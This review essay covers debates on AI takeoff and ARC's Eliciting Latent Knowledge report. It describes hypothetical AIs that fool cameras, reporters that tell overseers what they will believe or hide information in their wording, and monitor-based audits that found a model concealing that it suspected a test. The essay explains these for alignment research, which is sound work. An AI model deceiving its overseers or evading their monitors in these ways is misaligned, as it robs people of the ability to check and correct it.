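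The reviewer called their two years of investing in that field one of the biggest mistakes of their life. They now thought the field mostly made the world worse, partly because people helped AI companies move faster in the hope of better relations with them. They wished Yudkowsky would debate what to do next with Soares or John Wentworth, who already shared much of his outlook. The review is a striking account of how the dialogues affected one reader, but it gives no new reason to think Yudkowsky is right, since an argument can be wrong even if people have a financial interest in rejecting it.

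A commenter replied that Yudkowsky was quite wrong, because GPT models showed that a system could be fairly intelligent without being an agent. On this view, a language model simulates text and has no goals of its own, so it has no reason to seek power or deceive anyone. The commenter's one large worry was that companies would be under economic pressure to hand over more and more control, because agents get more done when they do not have to wait for a human.

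The same reviewer found the second log frustrating in places but thought it gave some of the best intuitions about consequentialism in AI. They also learned from Yudkowsky's point that most correct theories make no amazing new predictions and instead explain why several familiar ones hold.

One reviewer of the log with Tallinn was less impressed. The reviewer enjoyed the glimpse of how insiders talk to each other, but noticed that Tallinn would ask a question, get a very long answer and then explain that he had asked something else. The reviewer also thought that the debate had hardly advanced since Hanson and Yudkowsky's in 2008, and that both sides had ignored how little AI could do in the physical world, citing self-driving cars as an example. One commenter objected that self-driving cars already existed, and another thought Hanson's gradualist view had turned out much closer to the truth.

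Arnold also commented on two reviews in *The 2021 Review Phase*. He would have paid Ben Pace $50 for detailing what Pace had found valuable in the "Takeoff Speeds" log, but Pace was not eligible. Adam Shimi got $100 for setting out the mistakes that Yudkowsky criticises in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Arnold had struggled to get these points from the post itself.

### The Olympiad bet

In the comments on the "Takeoff Speeds" log, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement they could check. They gave different odds that by 2025 an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano first put the chance below 4%, then raised it to 8% after seeing from old papers that contestants had sometimes won gold by solving only four of the six problems. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

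Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). No money was involved. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credibility, because he had given that result twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that result 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any year from 2022 to 2025.

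In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI reported that its model scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Neither model solved the hardest problem, so his other forecast held up.

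Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result does little to settle the argument about takeoff. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, or by less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. But he had also warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Companies had spent little on theorem proving, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and sudden progress in a neglected field is fairly consistent with his view. He was also uneasy that most people in deep learning would probably have taken Yudkowsky's side of the bet.

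According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the medals were also weak evidence about AI progress. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved by then.

### Smooth progress, early arrival

Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to AI to make her calculations irrelevant, but Alexander found that this had not happened. More computing power and better algorithms had improved AI in a mostly predictable way. He did not think the move to longer reasoning around 2024 was big enough to count as a new paradigm.

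But Cotra's central date, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Because of this and smaller errors, she forecast that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that multiplies it by about 140,000 instead of about 600. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because deep learning would succeed early or because someone would find something better. Alexander thought Yudkowsky had been basically right, because deep learning had succeeded early.

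So far, the evidence on how gradually AI progresses favours Christiano over Yudkowsky. Coding assistants improved step by step, much as Christiano said they would, and companies are spending enormous sums on data centres. But Yudkowsky expected the economy to look normal until the end and never said that trends had to break early, so several years of smooth progress are only weak evidence against him. Christiano's own test also remains unresolved, because the world economy has not yet doubled within a four-year period, let alone within a single year.

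The dispute with Ngo is harder to judge. The Olympiad models look like the system Ngo had imagined, which would become very good at proofs without acquiring goals about the outside world. But Yudkowsky had said in the first log that a shallow mind with a huge memory might prove a theorem somewhat beyond human reach, so the medals are consistent with his view too. The commenter who worried about economic pressure was right about what companies would do, since they have turned language models into agents. This shows that agents are useful, which Ngo never denied. The dispute was over Yudkowsky's claim that an AI strong enough for a pivotal act would pursue outcomes and resist correction even if its developers had tried to build something more passive.

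## How the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report fared

While Christiano was arguing with Yudkowsky about takeoff in late 2021, he was also working on the narrower problem of how to get an AI to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded that year, published its first technical report on this problem in December. The report came 4th in the 2021 Review.

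### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates complicated machinery to protect a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of.

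Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in the room. People would approve of the video. But the predictor must have represented the trick somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the predictor to report such facts. More cameras would help only until the AI found plans that fooled all of them, and the owners would have to keep improving the cameras as the AI found new ways around them.

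The obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers could train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people are sure what happened, and hope that its answers stay truthful in hard cases. But two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly: a "direct translator", which converts what the predictor has calculated into human terms, and a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

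| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and the training data has no examples of it. Training reduces a model's errors on the data, and neither reporter makes any, so training can't distinguish between them. If the people labelling the videos make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes, while the direct translator's correct answers are counted as errors.

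In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, Scott Alexander imagines a chatbot that has learned to say whatever its user is most likely to believe. When the user asks for an important superintelligent insight, it blames all problems on the user's outgroup, and the user is delighted.

### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues treat research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either argue that the situation is implausible or find a new strategy. To win, the breaker must show that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong.

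In their main test case, the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". A direct translator works out the diamond's location in the human's net from the variables in the predictor's. Real models are messier, but the authors thought it would be odd for a good strategy to fail on such a simple case.

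In one round, the builder suggests that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the videos. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator knows what really happened, so training would now penalise a reporter that simulates the observer.

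The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough person, who checks all 100 flaws. In training, this reporter gives a wrong answer only when the predictor has failed to detect the tampering, and then the direct translator is wrong too, so the data still does not favour the direct translator. Later, the AI might fool the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulated person would miss this however carefully they checked, and the reporter would report that the diamond was safe.

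The builder next proposes giving people AI assistants that teach them new science. The breaker answers that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process people can follow. For example, a model might predict how proteins fold long before anyone had the resources to train one that explains why. The builder then tries imitative generalisation, which searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. But the best picture may contain nothing a person would recognise as a diamond. The authors call the problem of finding familiar things in an unfamiliar model "ontology identification", and regard it as a crucial part of ELK.

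"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" requires strategies to work in the worst case because one that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. The researchers also hoped this approach would be faster, since they could test ideas on paper instead of waiting for experiments. The drawback is that one conceivable failure, however unlikely, is enough to reject a strategy that might be useful in practice.

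### A contest for builders

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for an entry that survived every counterexample ARC had already described, even if a new counterexample could defeat it. An idea that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it was promising enough or if breaking it required a new idea.

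In some of the known counterexamples, direct translation was far more complicated than simulating a person. In others, the AI had cut off the cameras and controls and replaced them with a convincing simulation, so that nothing anyone did afterwards could reveal the tampering. ARC suspected that better data alone would not be enough, and that training would have to depend on what happened inside the model as well as on its answers.

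A major aim of the ELK contest was to teach people how ARC worked. In the rules, ARC encouraged entrants to ask "dumb questions" and offered feedback on rough outlines. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky recommended the contest to newcomers because they only had to make one move in a game, with several examples to copy, instead of solving an overwhelming research problem.

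The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. No proposal won a $50,000 prize. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered.

Sixteen people or teams won with versions of the same idea: rewarding a reporter for being useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI reads the reporter's answers and tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal activations, the numbers that represent its state. The hope was that honest answers would carry more useful information than a guess at what a person would believe. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. If the rules prevented that, it could hide the information in its answers to questions that people cannot check,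 such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only slightly. For example, in a series of thefts, the thief might put up the false picture faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator would report the diamond gone every time, while a human simulator would suddenly switch from "gone" to "safe". However, the predictor's activations may not change smoothly with the world. If it represents the world in sentences, inserting "not" is a tiny change with a large effect.

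Other winners wanted to train a series of reporters alongside increasingly powerful predictors, starting with a predictor simple enough for direct translation to be easy. ARC compared this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system will stay honest if it learns honesty early, since staying honest requires only small updates. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that starts representing the world in a completely new way. The reporter would then need to learn a new translation, which might be harder than learning to simulate a person.

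### What voters rewarded

*Voting Results for the 2021 Review* also includes five posts closely related to the report:

| Place | Post | Author | Connection with ELK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | *My research methodology* | Paul Christiano | An earlier account of how he proposes strategies and looks for stories in which they fail |
| 48 | *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* | Buck Shlegeris | The different reasons a researcher might have for assuming the worst |
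| 62 | *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* | Ajeya Cotra | Practising on existing models that may know more about a task than their supervisors |
| 73 | *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* | Paul Christiano | Testing whether a model that learns honesty on easy questions stays honest on hard ones |
| 79 | *Imitative Generalisation* | Beth Barnes | The strategy that fails if the best picture of the world contains no diamond |

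Akash, who had entered the contest soon after moving to Berkeley, won $200 for a review about its effect on newcomers. In early 2022, ELK was one of the main topics of conversation among alignment researchers there. People held weekend retreats on it and tried out strategies on each other over meals. A friend Akash invited to come and work on it later joined Anthropic. Akash guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500.

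Akash learned most from seeing the builder-breaker method in action, but thought the report read like a paper with no introduction or discussion section. People asked whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, and how anyone would get such a powerful predictor without it having already overpowered humanity. Akash also found the argument for worst-case work unconvincing, and would have preferred to rank strategies by how much they reduced the risk. He asked what ARC would do if AGI were two years away and it still had no worst-case solution. He also acknowledged that the ELK craze might have reduced independent thinking.

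Vaniver won $100 for a review that called the report very well made. Vaniver thought it was one of the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the AI safety community. Vaniver suspected that many readers did not realise how old the problem was, but thought the authors still deserved credit for "the excellent packaging".

A third reviewer wrote mainly because the report had no review yet and was "way too important to get dropped". They praised it as thorough and well crafted, although they had given up after the first few pages. Someone reviewing another of Christiano's posts, almost certainly *My research methodology*, thought that post was a better introduction to his work. This reviewer found the ELK report less grounded in the danger AI poses to humanity, and complained that it spent ten times as much space on a single idea.

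None of these reviewers credited the report with a result, and it did not claim to have solved anything. It stated an old problem more precisely, but the reviewers who liked it most praised how it explained the problem and got people working on it. This suggests that voters mainly valued the report as a teaching text. Two posts containing important ingredients of the report came about 70 places lower, which fits this interpretation. But a few reviews cannot show why 238 people voted as they did. The report would probably also have ranked lower without the contest, whose prize money gave many people a reason to spend weeks on it.

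### Where the problem stands

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either solving ELK or clearly understanding why it is hard. The contest helped more with understanding the difficulty. LessWrong's topic page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which lists posts as late as May 2025, still calls ELK an open problem.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), was the best-known early attempt at the problem on real language models. They turned each yes-or-no question into two opposite statements and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to give the statements probabilities p and q that minimize (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)². The first term pushes the probabilities to add up to 1, and the second pushes the smaller one toward 0, so that the probe clearly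 favors one statement. The training uses no human answers that the probe could learn to copy. But a person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's knowledge, so a probe that reports what the model expects a person to believe could score as well as one that reports what the model knows.

In 2023, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt. Probes of the network's middle layers usually found the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. They also worked, though less well, on questions harder than those in their training data, which is encouraging for the simple strategy of training on easy cases. But the researchers had planted the errors and knew all the answers, so the experiment did not test the probes on anything that humans could not have worked out.

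The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued with theory, and in 2022 it described formalising the "presumption of independence" as central to its approach to ELK. This presumption means estimating a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC hoped to use such reasoning to explain why a predictor expects to see a diamond on camera. If the usual explanation failed in a new case, that would be a warning of tampering, and people wouldn't have to find where the model represents the diamond. In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a neural network's outputs from its structure more accurately than by running it on random inputs.

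Anthropic's researchers have made more practical progress. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. This closely resembles the most popular winning idea in ARC's contest. ARC's objection also applies, because the first copy could score well by hiding information in its wording. The researchers acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful.

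The descriptions became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. This is good evidence that the tool is useful, but it does not rule out the failures ARC worries about, which would occur when nobody has another way to check.

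Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a simpler tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Their improved version better revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning.

MIRI had tried to make the problem easier with its *Visible Thoughts Project and Bounty Announcement*, which came 95th and aimed to encourage AI systems that think in ways people can read. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why reading a model's written reasoning may no longer be enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey finds that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and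 Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models. But his team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes something even closer to ARC's reporter. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, plans to train a model on many experiments on another model, then on oversight tasks whose answers Transluce can verify. People could then ask the trained model whether the other model has a goal it would not admit to. The plan still relies on honesty carrying over from questions people can check to ones they can't, which is where the SmartVault's first reporter failed.

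AI systems can now do some alignment research, but ELK is a poor fit for them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), automated researchers outperformed 28 experienced humans at reducing problems such as deception and sycophancy, for which public benchmarks exist. The paper gives ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise, because fallible people have to judge whether a solution works.
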